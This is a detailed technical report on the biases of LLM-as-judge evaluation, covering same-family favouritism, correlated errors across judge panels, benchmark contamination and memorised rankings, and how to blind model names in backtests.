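When the available documents don't show whether two models are related, a team can look for signs of a link in the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues used LLM-DNA, which turns each model's responses to a fixed set of prompts into a vector and measures the distance between two models' vectors. They cite earlier work on 305 models in which models of the same lineage were much closer together than models of different lineages.

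The distances they measured are hard to interpret. Qwen and GPT models were only 0.045 to 0.065 apart, which is as close as models within one family. Distillation could explain this, but so could similar web text or training goals. OpenAI accuses Moonshot of distilling its models, yet Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 was the most distant model, at 0.103 to 0.145 from all the others, including two from OpenAI. The distances came from only five prompts, so they neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

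Tracing works better when the possible answers are few and known. Li and colleagues' classifier usually identified the right student, but it had only three to choose from, each with a single teacher. A commercial model may have learned from many teachers in unknown proportions, and its actual teachers may not be among the candidates. At best, these methods show which candidate a model most resembles. They can neither prove nor rule out that it trained on a particular candidate's text.

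For a judge with open weights, the team can also measure how predictable the judge finds each compared model's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges gave the words in same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, that they gave the words in other families' answers. Adding this measure to a statistical model of the verdicts reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%. The paper warns that this doesn't prove predictability causes the effect, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. Plain prose is predictable to any judge, so it is more useful to compare several judges on the same answers. If one judge finds model A's answers unusually predictable and the others don't, the team should check that pair more closely.

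### One judge or a panel

A single outside judge is the simplest choice. Only one row in the lineage record has to be free of links to the compared families, and the same judge decides every comparison. But if a link is missing from the record, there are no other judges to dilute its effect on the verdicts.

A panel limits the influence of each judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller judges from separate families instead of one large judge. Their panel outperformed the large judge, was less biased towards related models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

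A family-balanced panel has one judge from each family and keeps all of them for every comparison. If a judge gives its own family a lift of L points and the panel averages the verdicts of k equally weighted judges, the panel's lift is L/k. With the lift of 6.7 points measured in *Who Judges Matters* and a panel of four,

6.7 / 4 ≈ 1.7 points.

If the related model won 8 of the 10 past comparisons in a backtest, a judge that leans toward that model by 1.7 points will agree with the past results more often by 1.7 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about one point.

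If both compared models have a related judge on the panel, the two lifts offset each other, and they cancel out if they are equal. Lifts of 8 points on one side and 3 on the other leave a difference of (8 − 3)/4, or 1.25 points. The panel is therefore balanced only when both models have a judge from their own family. A model without one is at a disadvantage against every model that has one.

Majority voting dilutes the lift less than averaging does. In a panel of three, the related judge decides the result only when the other two disagree. If the compared models are evenly matched and the other two judges vote independently, those judges disagree half the time, so a 6.7-point lift adds about 3.4 points to the related model's win rate. Averaging the three verdicts would add 2.2 points.

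The third design drops each judge whenever a model from its own family is in the comparison. This removes every known same-family lift, but different comparisons then have different judges. With the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges of *Who Judges Matters*, only Llama and Gemma could judge a comparison between a Qwen and a Yi model. Two judges can tie, and Gemma named a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so the result would depend mostly on Llama. Including a judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel, so the choice of panel members also matters.

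If a strong outside judge exists for all the compared models, the team should use it, alone or with others like it. If the comparisons cover most of the major families, there may be no such judge. The team can then run a balanced panel and recount the same votes without the related judges, which requires no new judging. Where the winner changes, the related judges decided the result, and the team should get a human verdict. Averaging over a panel also dilutes the effect of unknown links between judges and models, which dropping the related judges doesn't address.

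### Shared mistakes across families

Diluting one judge's bias is a different matter from correcting mistakes that all the judges make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

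effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a set of pairwise preferences, the panel scored 92.7% and the best single judge 95.5%. A team can't know in advance which judge will be best, but these results are a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as confirmation.

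Judges from different families were still correlated. The most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56), while the two same-family pairs were at about 0.44. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, less than the full panel. Some of the correlation comes from items that are hard or ambiguous for everyone, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on this task.

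*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixed-family juries were less accurate than they would be if their judges' errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and decision models, a different type of automated judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but its data can't separate them.

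A mistake shared by all the judges favours a compared model only if that model makes the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models gain from sharing a judge's mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

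Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each judge and model from their multiple-choice answers, using a score called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is how often the two would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. For example, if two models are right on 80% and 70% of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 56% and choose the same wrong option on another 2%, so chance agreement is 58%. If they actually choose the same option on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

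All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. This effect can reverse a ranking. For example, a Qwen2.5-72B judge marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

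The control isn't perfect, because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can differ from its accuracy in free text. The finding still matters for outside judges because the effect extended to similar models from other families. A team can also check CAPA when a model's lineage is recorded as "unknown". It requires only the two models' answers to questions with known solutions, and final answers are enough when a provider doesn't release probabilities.

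### Weaker judges and older judges

Excluding every related model may leave only judges that are weaker than the models they compare. Kim and colleagues examined this by using each model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

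A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of four-option questions and makes its errors independently of the compared models. A model that is right on 90% matches the judge's answer on

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 64%

of the questions, and a model that is right on 80% matches it on 58%. The real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, so a weak judge makes good models look more alike even when it favours neither. A more capable judge reduces this problem but brings back the previous one. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they differ in company and architecture.

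A judge whose training cutoff is earlier than the compared models' release can't have trained on their outputs, but it may also be bad at judging them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) trained judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from four older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from five stronger and mostly newer ones. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. Across three judge models and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers.

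A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so that drop doesn't prove that the judges had gone out of date. The retraining results are better evidence because they hold the test answers fixed. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on the answers of the older, weaker models. On the older models' answers, they scored at most 3.3 points lower than judges trained on those answers, and sometimes scored higher. A newer judge can therefore replay old comparisons with little loss of skill, though it has had more chance to see their published results. An older judge avoids that exposure but may do worse on the new models the team wants to evaluate. These experiments used specialised judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may differ for a large general-purpose judge.

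Retraining an outside judge on newer outputs also makes it related to the models that wrote them. Singh and colleagues' setup reduces this risk because both answers in each pair came from the same model and the label came from a known solution, so the judge couldn't learn from the verdicts that one model is better than another. A teacher model still wrote the explanations in the training data, so it belongs in the lineage record.

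A backtest that reuses a judge's training questions can overstate the judge's skill, even when all the answers are new. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on new answers to both training questions and unfamiliar ones. The judges were less accurate on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points.

### Does an auditor from another family help?

A team can keep its judge and have a second model check the judge's work. Wang and colleagues tested whether that second model should come from another family. They took questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology and added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a certain answer. In the main setup, Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and an auditor from another family read its reasoning and gave the final answer. In the same-family version, Qwen2.5-7B answered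 first and Qwen2.5-72B was the auditor. The table shows the share of correct final answers for each type of cue.

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-72B alone) | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| Same family (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
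| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family isn't enough, and point out that GPT-4o did better than the same-family auditor on three of the four cues. But the same-family auditor had a higher mean than four of the five outside auditors, and three of those outside auditors did worse than no audit. GPT-4o's 1.7-point lead in the mean is within sampling error, since each single-cue figure comes from only 200 questions. The comparison is also uneven because the same-family auditor was checking a much smaller model's work.

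Outside auditors did better on a second task, choosing the better of two responses after the user had stated a preference. All five scored between 45.0% and 53.0%, compared with 40.5% for the same-family auditor and 25.5% for Qwen2.5-72B alone. This task is closer to what a judge does in a backtest, but the errors came from cues in the prompt. Neither task tested whether an outside auditor corrects favouritism towards related models.

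A model's own resistance to the cues was a poor guide to its value as an auditor. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model on three of the four cues when it answered alone, yet it had the lowest mean as an auditor. When Wang and colleagues selected auditors by LLM-DNA distance from the judge and the auditors' own resistance, they picked Kimi every time, and accuracy on held-out questions was 66.0%. When they also used each auditor's measured results on a separate calibration sample, accuracy rose to 88.4%, compared with 80.5% without an audit. A team choosing among outside judges should test each one on a labelled sample of the comparisons it cares about, because a judge can be distant from the compared models and still be poor.

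## Testing whether the judge remembers published rankings and votes

A judge with no known link to the compared models may still have been trained on their rankings. Its training text can include leaderboards, news reports and public datasets that contain the same outcomes a backtest uses as labels. Researchers who test language models on old financial forecasts have the same problem, which they call lookahead bias, when a model predicts something that was already in its training text. They have developed several tests for it, and a team can adapt most of them to judges.

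### Rankings, votes and benchmark prompts

A remembered leaderboard position helps a judge only if it can tell which model wrote each answer. Hiding the models' names does not stop a judge from using a memorised human vote, because the vote applies to two particular answers and the judge only has to recognise their wording. Earlier exposure to a prompt from a judge benchmark can also help, even though it contains no verdict, because the judge may have learned a correct answer to the question or trained on labelled pairs that resemble the test.

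Rankings are probably easier to remember than votes. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation increased with a model's size and with the number of times a text appeared in its training data. Many articles may report that one well-known model beat another, while a single vote may appear in only one dataset. But datasets get reused. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the judge benchmark RewardBench took many of its answer pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, although its makers checked the labels by hand. A reward model trained on MT-Bench's released votes may therefore be tested on some of the same answers in RewardBench.

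### Skywork's training data and RewardBench

RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. In October 2024, a model from Skywork AI ranked first on its leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team told them of a possible overlap between the benchmark and the model's training data. A search for shared runs of at least seven words matched 673 of the test prompts, or 23%, to 5,402 prompts in a training set of about 82,000 pairs.

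The overlap seems to have been accidental. Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the questions and the answers after receiving an empty chat template. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, published the details in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. He thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts, which would explain why Llama reproduced them. By his count, mathematics and coding tasks account for 530 of the 673 matches.

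The overlap did not visibly raise Skywork's scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both reward models. Scores rose from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger model, built on Gemma, and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller one, built on Llama. Their scores on the reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and code, rose by 2.0 and 0.5 points respectively. The cleaned data still matched 460 test prompts, but removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

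Results on the newer *RewardBench 2* agree with this. The original Gemma model scored 75.8 and the cleaned one 75.3. If the overlap had inflated the original model's score on the first benchmark, its lead over the cleaned model should have been larger there. Instead, it was half a point behind. Differences this small could easily be noise.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the scores rose because many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. *RM-R1* (2025) found another defect: in every Magpie Ultra pair, the rejected answer contained a stray chat-formatting marker and the accepted answer did not, so a reward model could learn to detect the marker instead of assessing quality. But the cleaning removed only about 5,000 of the nearly 28,000 pairs, so most of this shortcut remained. Tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also suggest that the data was poor. A reward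 model trained on Magpie Ultra averaged 55.5 across seven benchmarks, compared with 67.0 for one trained on a similar dataset written by Llama 3.1 70B.

This case is reassuring only about overlap in prompts. The Magpie Ultra pairs contained Llama's own answers, labeled by a reward model called ArmoRM, so the overlap the search found was in the prompts, not in RewardBench's answers or labels. A judge trained on the actual votes in a backtest could gain far more. The number of matching prompts also poorly predicts how much a score is inflated. Preference 700K, a widely used training set, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than Skywork's data did, yet the reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on it scored only 86.9 and 88.1.

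*RewardBench 2* reduces the risk by drawing about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased questions by real users. Its makers also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations of language models, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later run on finished models. They did not compare the prompts with the data used to train reward models. The main protection there is that the user prompts were unpublished, and it weakens once the benchmark is public because later judges may train on it.

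Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original, but that drop doesn't measure leakage. The new tasks are harder, and each prompt usually has four answers instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

### Memory strength and loading

A model may remember an outcome without using that memory in its forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, separate the two with a contamination model:

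forecast = μ(X) + γ · L · ε.

Here X is the information available at the time, μ(X) is the best forecast anyone could make from it, and ε is the surprise, the part of the outcome nobody could have predicted. The memory strength L is how much of this particular outcome the model memorized in training, and the loading γ is how much such memories affect its forecasts. Both run from 0 to 1.

Under this model, the expected squared error is (1 − γL)² times what it would be without memory. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, it falls to 0.6², or 36%, of its value without memory, even though the LLM reasons no better. If either L or γ is zero, memory does not affect the forecast.

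Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date. The prompt contained no news, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They measured L as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The model's training data ends in December 2023, and L stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about dates in 2024.

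They then tested for the loading by having the model classify 91,357 real headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up in classification predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. In the contamination model, stronger predictions where memory is stronger mean that γ is above zero, but the test doesn't measure its size. A second application, which predicted companies' capital spending from earnings calls, produced a weaker result (t = 2.01). In that application, L was below 0.2 in 96% of cases, indicating little memory.

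Something other than memory could also explain the headline result. The press writes most about days when share prices move sharply, so a correct reading of the news could predict larger returns on the days the model remembers best. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024 and found no significant effect, as their theory predicts. But L was almost constant at zero that year, so the test had hardly any variation to work with. The method also requires the probabilities behind the model's answers, which not every provider releases.

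### Models that cannot know the outcome

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each annual cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For headlines from each year, they compared the model whose training data ended the year before with the 2024 model, whose training data could have included nearly all the outcomes.

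The differences between the 2024 model's classifications and those of the earlier models predicted returns. Yan and colleagues call this the lookahead premium and put it at 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation, with a t-statistic of 10.65. The total gain from exposure to later text was smaller, at 4.7 basis points, with the predictive strength of the full classifications rising from 28.3 to 33.0.

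Each round of pretraining took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which many laboratories could afford, but the resulting models are too weak for most judging. The 2024 version scored about 24% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%. It can classify a headline, but it couldn't reliably compare two expert answers. Such a model also may not be independent of other LLMs. Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn each year's documents into training questions and answers, using only words from the document and a list of basic connecting words. This restriction was meant to keep out later facts, but the model still learned from text DeepSeek had written.

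A ladder of dated checkpoints is a set of versions of one model that share a design but have different training cutoffs. If each version's performance drops on outcomes after its own cutoff, memory is the likely cause. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this with small dated models, including DatedGPT. For each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave each model only the date and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2%. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

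The ladder's estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. For the five versions with enough outcomes on both sides of the cutoff, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every confidence interval included zero. A cleaner comparison tests neighbouring versions on the same quarters, those between their cutoffs, but each comparison had only 16 to 20 quarters, and the narrowest confidence interval was 0.61 wide.

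The baseline result is more useful for judges. A version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it couldn't have read about. It beat chance without any memory of most outcomes, apparently because its guesses about dates and eras happened to fit the record, so its 0.64 would have looked like memory if compared with chance. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a set of dated models that could not have known the answers.

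Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether memory improved actual forecasts of economic growth. Models that could have known the outcomes had forecast errors between 3.4% smaller and 0.9% larger than those of the dated models. The test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13% or more, so it could have missed an effect of the size they estimated.

### Asking for the winner without showing the answers

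Using these methods on judges relies on an analogy. Gao and colleagues tested language models on share prices and capital spending, and Arunkumar and colleagues tested them on economic growth. Their results show that language models can recall dated economic outcomes, but they don't show that judges recall leaderboards or votes. The Skywork case involves judges directly, but it covers only their exposure to prompts.

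The simplest adaptation is a names-only probe. The team gives the judge two model names, the name of a leaderboard and a month, but no prompts or outputs, and asks which model ranked higher. The judge may answer "unknown". The team asks about each pair in both orders and records how often the judge names a model and how often those answers are right.

This test also needs a stronger baseline than chance, because a judge that has never seen the leaderboard can still guess that version 4 beats version 3, or that a model with 70 billion parameters beats one with 7 billion. A fairer baseline is a judge whose training ended before the results appeared, or a fixed rule that picks the newer or larger model. If the judge names the right model for 85% of pairs and the older judge does so for 72%, only 13 of the judge's 35 points above chance are evidence of memory.

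The probe can also detect knowledge of a general reputation rather than memory of a particular result. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, studied this problem with companies. A model may predict that Nvidia's shares rose on a given date because it remembers what happened on that date or because it regards Nvidia as a strong company. They asked about each company on twelve dates and measured how much the model's confidence varied. Confidence that changes with the date suggests that the model remembers particular outcomes, since a general belief about the company would tend to keep it steady.

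A team can ask the judge which of two models ranked higher on several leaderboards or in several months, preferably including some where the order reversed. A judge whose answers follow the reversals has memorized results, while one that always names the same model has learned only that model's reputation. Both are a problem because a judge should rely on the answers in front of it, although a belief about a company can be a legitimate part of a forecast.

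A second probe adds the prompt but still withholds the answers. The team should compare its accuracy with what the judge achieves from the names alone. If A won 80% of the comparisons in the backtest, a judge that always names A scores 80% without remembering any votes. Any improvement on that could come from remembered votes, or from knowing that A is good at mathematics and poor at poetry. To tell these apart, the team can swap each prompt for another of similar subject and difficulty. If accuracy stays the same, the judge is using general knowledge about the models, but if it falls, the judge has probably linked the original prompts to their outcomes.

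Both probes measure how well the judge remembers published rankings and votes, but not how much that memory affects its verdicts. A judge might be able to name every winner on a leaderboard and still be unable to use that knowledge when it reads anonymous answers.

Conversely, a judge can fail both probes and still remember votes, because its memory may depend on the wording of the answers. A direct test would compare how often the judge agrees with published votes and with unpublished votes from the same site, months and models. Higher agreement with the published votes would suggest memory, provided the site chose at random which votes to publish. Only the site's operator or a collaborator can run this test.

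If the judge's training data is searchable, the team can search it for the answers from released votes. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model, for 14-word passages from US central bank documents. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. A similar search would show whether the judge could have read the answers, but not whether it remembers which one won.

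Inferring exposure from how well the judge predicts a text doesn't require the training data, but this method did badly in the same study. Among documents of the same type and year, it separated those in the corpus from those not found there with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

Telling the judge to ignore published rankings probably won't solve the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues cite experiments in which models recalled past economic figures even after being told to respect a historical cutoff. Li, Wang and Ma reduce the influence of memory while the model writes its answer. They run the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memories, then subtract part of the second result from the first. With this correction, the correlation between eleven models' rankings on 2010–2020 data and on 2025 data rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The method might work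 for judges with open weights, but that extends the analogy further.

### Agreement before and after the cutoff

A backtest can show whether exposure affects the verdicts if it includes comparisons from before and after the judge's training cutoff. Memory would produce a drop in agreement after the cutoff, but newer comparisons may also be harder, for example because the models have become more alike. A control judge whose cutoff precedes both periods can show how much the difficulty changed.

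In a hypothetical test, the judge has a cutoff in September 2025 and a control judge has one in December 2024. The earlier comparisons and their published results date from January to June 2025, and the later ones from January to June 2026.

| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge under test | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Control judge | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

The control cannot have read the results from either period, so its drop of 4 points estimates the change in difficulty. The excess for the judge under test is

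(84 − 71) − (74 − 70) = 9 points.

On this estimate, the judge would have scored 75% on the earlier comparisons without prior exposure. Its 71% score on the later comparisons is a better guide to how it will perform on new models than its 84% on the earlier ones or an average of the two.

The control matters because a comparison without one can hide the effect of memory as well as exaggerate it. In Gao and colleagues' headline test, the overall link between the model's classifications and share returns was about twice as strong in 2024, after the training cutoff, as in the years before it. A before-and-after comparison would therefore not have revealed lookahead bias, although they found signs of it in the earlier period with their other test.

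The excess includes every effect of exposure, including any preference the judge acquired by training on the compared models' outputs. The names-only probe helps narrow down the cause. If remembered results match the labels 95% of the time and the judge's unaided agreement is 75%, memory raises agreement on the remembered comparisons by 20 points on average. The judge would then have to remember 45% of all comparisons to produce a 9-point excess. If the probe shows it knows the ranking for only 10% of them, remembered rankings can explain about 2 points. The other 7 must come from something else, such as memorised votes, favouritism or chance.

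The calculation also assumes that the change in difficulty affects both judges equally. An older control may judge newer answers less accurately because of its age, as Singh and colleagues' results suggest. If age accounts for 2 points of the control's 4-point drop, the comparisons became only 2 points harder and the real excess is 11. A control much weaker than the judge under test causes a similar problem, because a judge near 50% accuracy has little room to fall when comparisons become harder. The best control is therefore an older judge with similar accuracy on comparisons that neither judge could have seen.

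Published training cutoffs can be wrong. The last central bank document that Arunkumar and colleagues found in OLMo-2's main corpus was from November 2022, a year before the cutoff in the model's documentation. A team should leave out comparisons from the months around the stated cutoff and check the date with the names-only probe. The judge should answer correctly less often about results published after its real cutoff.

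Even an excess of 9 points can be hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 comparisons in each period, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 points, assuming the four percentages are independent. With 200 comparisons, the interval includes zero. Detecting a true excess of 9 points with 80% probability takes about 720 comparisons per period, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 6,500. The team needs somewhat fewer comparisons if both judges tend to find the same ones difficult and it analyses their verdicts in pairs.

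Public voting sites can supply thousands of comparisons, far more than the 100 quarters of economic data that Arunkumar and colleagues had. But a thousand votes between the same two models give the judge only one ranking to remember. To estimate the uncertainty from remembered rankings, the team should resample whole pairs of models instead of individual votes. A backtest with only a few models will then give a wide interval, however many votes it contains.

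## Hiding model names from the judge

Blinding means removing names and other explicit marks of origin from everything the judge reads. It is the easiest way to keep a judge from applying a remembered ranking or favouring an answer because of the name attached to it. But blinding doesn't change the answers' wording, so a judge that favours a model's writing style will still favour that model.

### The blinding procedure

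The records of old comparisons can reveal a model's identity in several places.

| Place | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Response from GPT-5.5" | Use a neutral identifier |
| Filename or folder | claude_final.md | Rename at random |
| Metadata | Author, software, time of creation | Copy the text into a new plain file |
| Dates | Model's release month, date of the vote | Delete, unless the task needs them |
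| The answer itself | "As Grok, I would say..." | Replace the name with a neutral phrase |

The team should search every answer for the same list of model and developer names, and for mentions of a knowledge cutoff. Some questions ask the model who made it or which chatbot is best. Because the name is part of the answer to these questions, dropping the comparison is safer than editing it.

The AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt, reproduced in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), labels the two outputs "m" and "M" and has the judge return the label of the better one. It also includes a sentence explaining that the verdicts will go towards a leaderboard of language models. A backtest doesn't need that sentence, so a team worried that the judge remembers rankings can leave it out.

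Identifiers should not hint at quality. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four LLMs scored strategies for defending against cyberattacks. A weak strategy gained 1.68 points over its anonymous score when it was labeled optimal, and a strong one lost 0.44 points when it was labeled poor. Names such as "baseline", "candidate" or "best_checkpoint", common in developers' files, could have the same effect.

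The order of the answers can also bias the judge. Xu and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. For stronger judges, using both orders reduced position bias by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. When a judge ranks many answers at once, there are too many orders to try them all. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple alternative, which is to label the responses "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on, shuffle them separately for each judge, and store the key that links labels to models where the judge can't read it.

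After the judge has given its verdicts, the team can test the blinding by asking it, in a new conversation, to guess which model wrote each answer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models in two ways, first asking each model whether it had written a text itself and then asking which of the ten had written it. A model that always answers "no" to the first question is right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy on that question means little. It is better to compare how often the judge says it wrote its own texts with how often it says it wrote other models' texts.

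A test can leak its own answer. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether models can tell who wrote a piece of code, at first listed the candidate authors in the same order as their solutions. Most judges scored between 86% and 99% by following that order. After this was corrected, the best score was 82%, on a pair of authors that length alone could separate 89% of the time. Every judge scored below chance on two other pairs because the judges could tell the styles apart but matched them to the wrong names.

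A score well below chance doesn't prove that the blinding worked, because a judge that mistakes A's answers for B's may give A the benefit of B's reputation. A high score means the judge can still identify the models, and the team should check the answers it identified correctly for a name or date that the blinding missed. If there are none, the judge is probably recognising a fingerprint (regularities of wording, format or content), which blinding doesn't remove. Even a score at chance doesn't rule out favouritism, as Li and colleagues found with their student models.

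### "Your own" and "another language model"

A model's name shows whether the judge wrote the answer, and it also triggers the judge's associations with that model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the first effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by using labels that named no model.

The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, also wanted material without any prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200. Each sentence described an event, character, setting or style for a story, but no model wrote the story. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the elements depend on one another) and tellability (whether they add up to something worth telling).

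For each judge, Chae and colleagues picked 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The difference was 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. The true source made no significant difference. Selections averaged about 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the other, regardless of who had made them. Chae and colleagues treated two selections as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points, so the label's effect was large enough to decide a close comparison.

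Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored their "own" selections higher and those of "another language model" lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the other model's more. Labelling only one of the two answers doesn't solve the problem, because either label changes most judges' scores.

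The effect also appeared in ordinary text, though it was smaller and less uniform. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a similar style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Chae and colleagues haven't tested tasks with a verifiable answer, where a judge has more evidence to use than the label.

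A pipeline can accidentally identify an answer as the judge's own by placing it in the judge's turn in a conversation, as some systems do when a model reviews and improves its own work. Few backtests would do so explicitly.

### Real names carry reputations

Showing a judge the models' real names can counteract self-preference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then judged all the posts without names, with the right names and with two sets of wrong names.

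Without names, Gemini chose its own post as the best of the three 45.3% of the time. With the correct names, that fell to 11.3%, and when the same posts carried Claude's name, it rose to 51.4%. Gemini's name evidently made it less likely to choose its own posts, whether or not it recognized the name as its own. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. A preference for its own work and a preference for the Claude name predict the same result for Claude, so the experiment can't separate them.

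The study covered only ten titles, and each false-label condition changed all three names at once, so a post's share of the votes also depended on its rivals' names. Scores for separate qualities such as coherence moved much less than the choice of a winner, by at most 12 points out of 100. The models' reputations may also have changed since 2025. It still holds that a name can help or harm an answer, and that the judge's own name isn't always an advantage.

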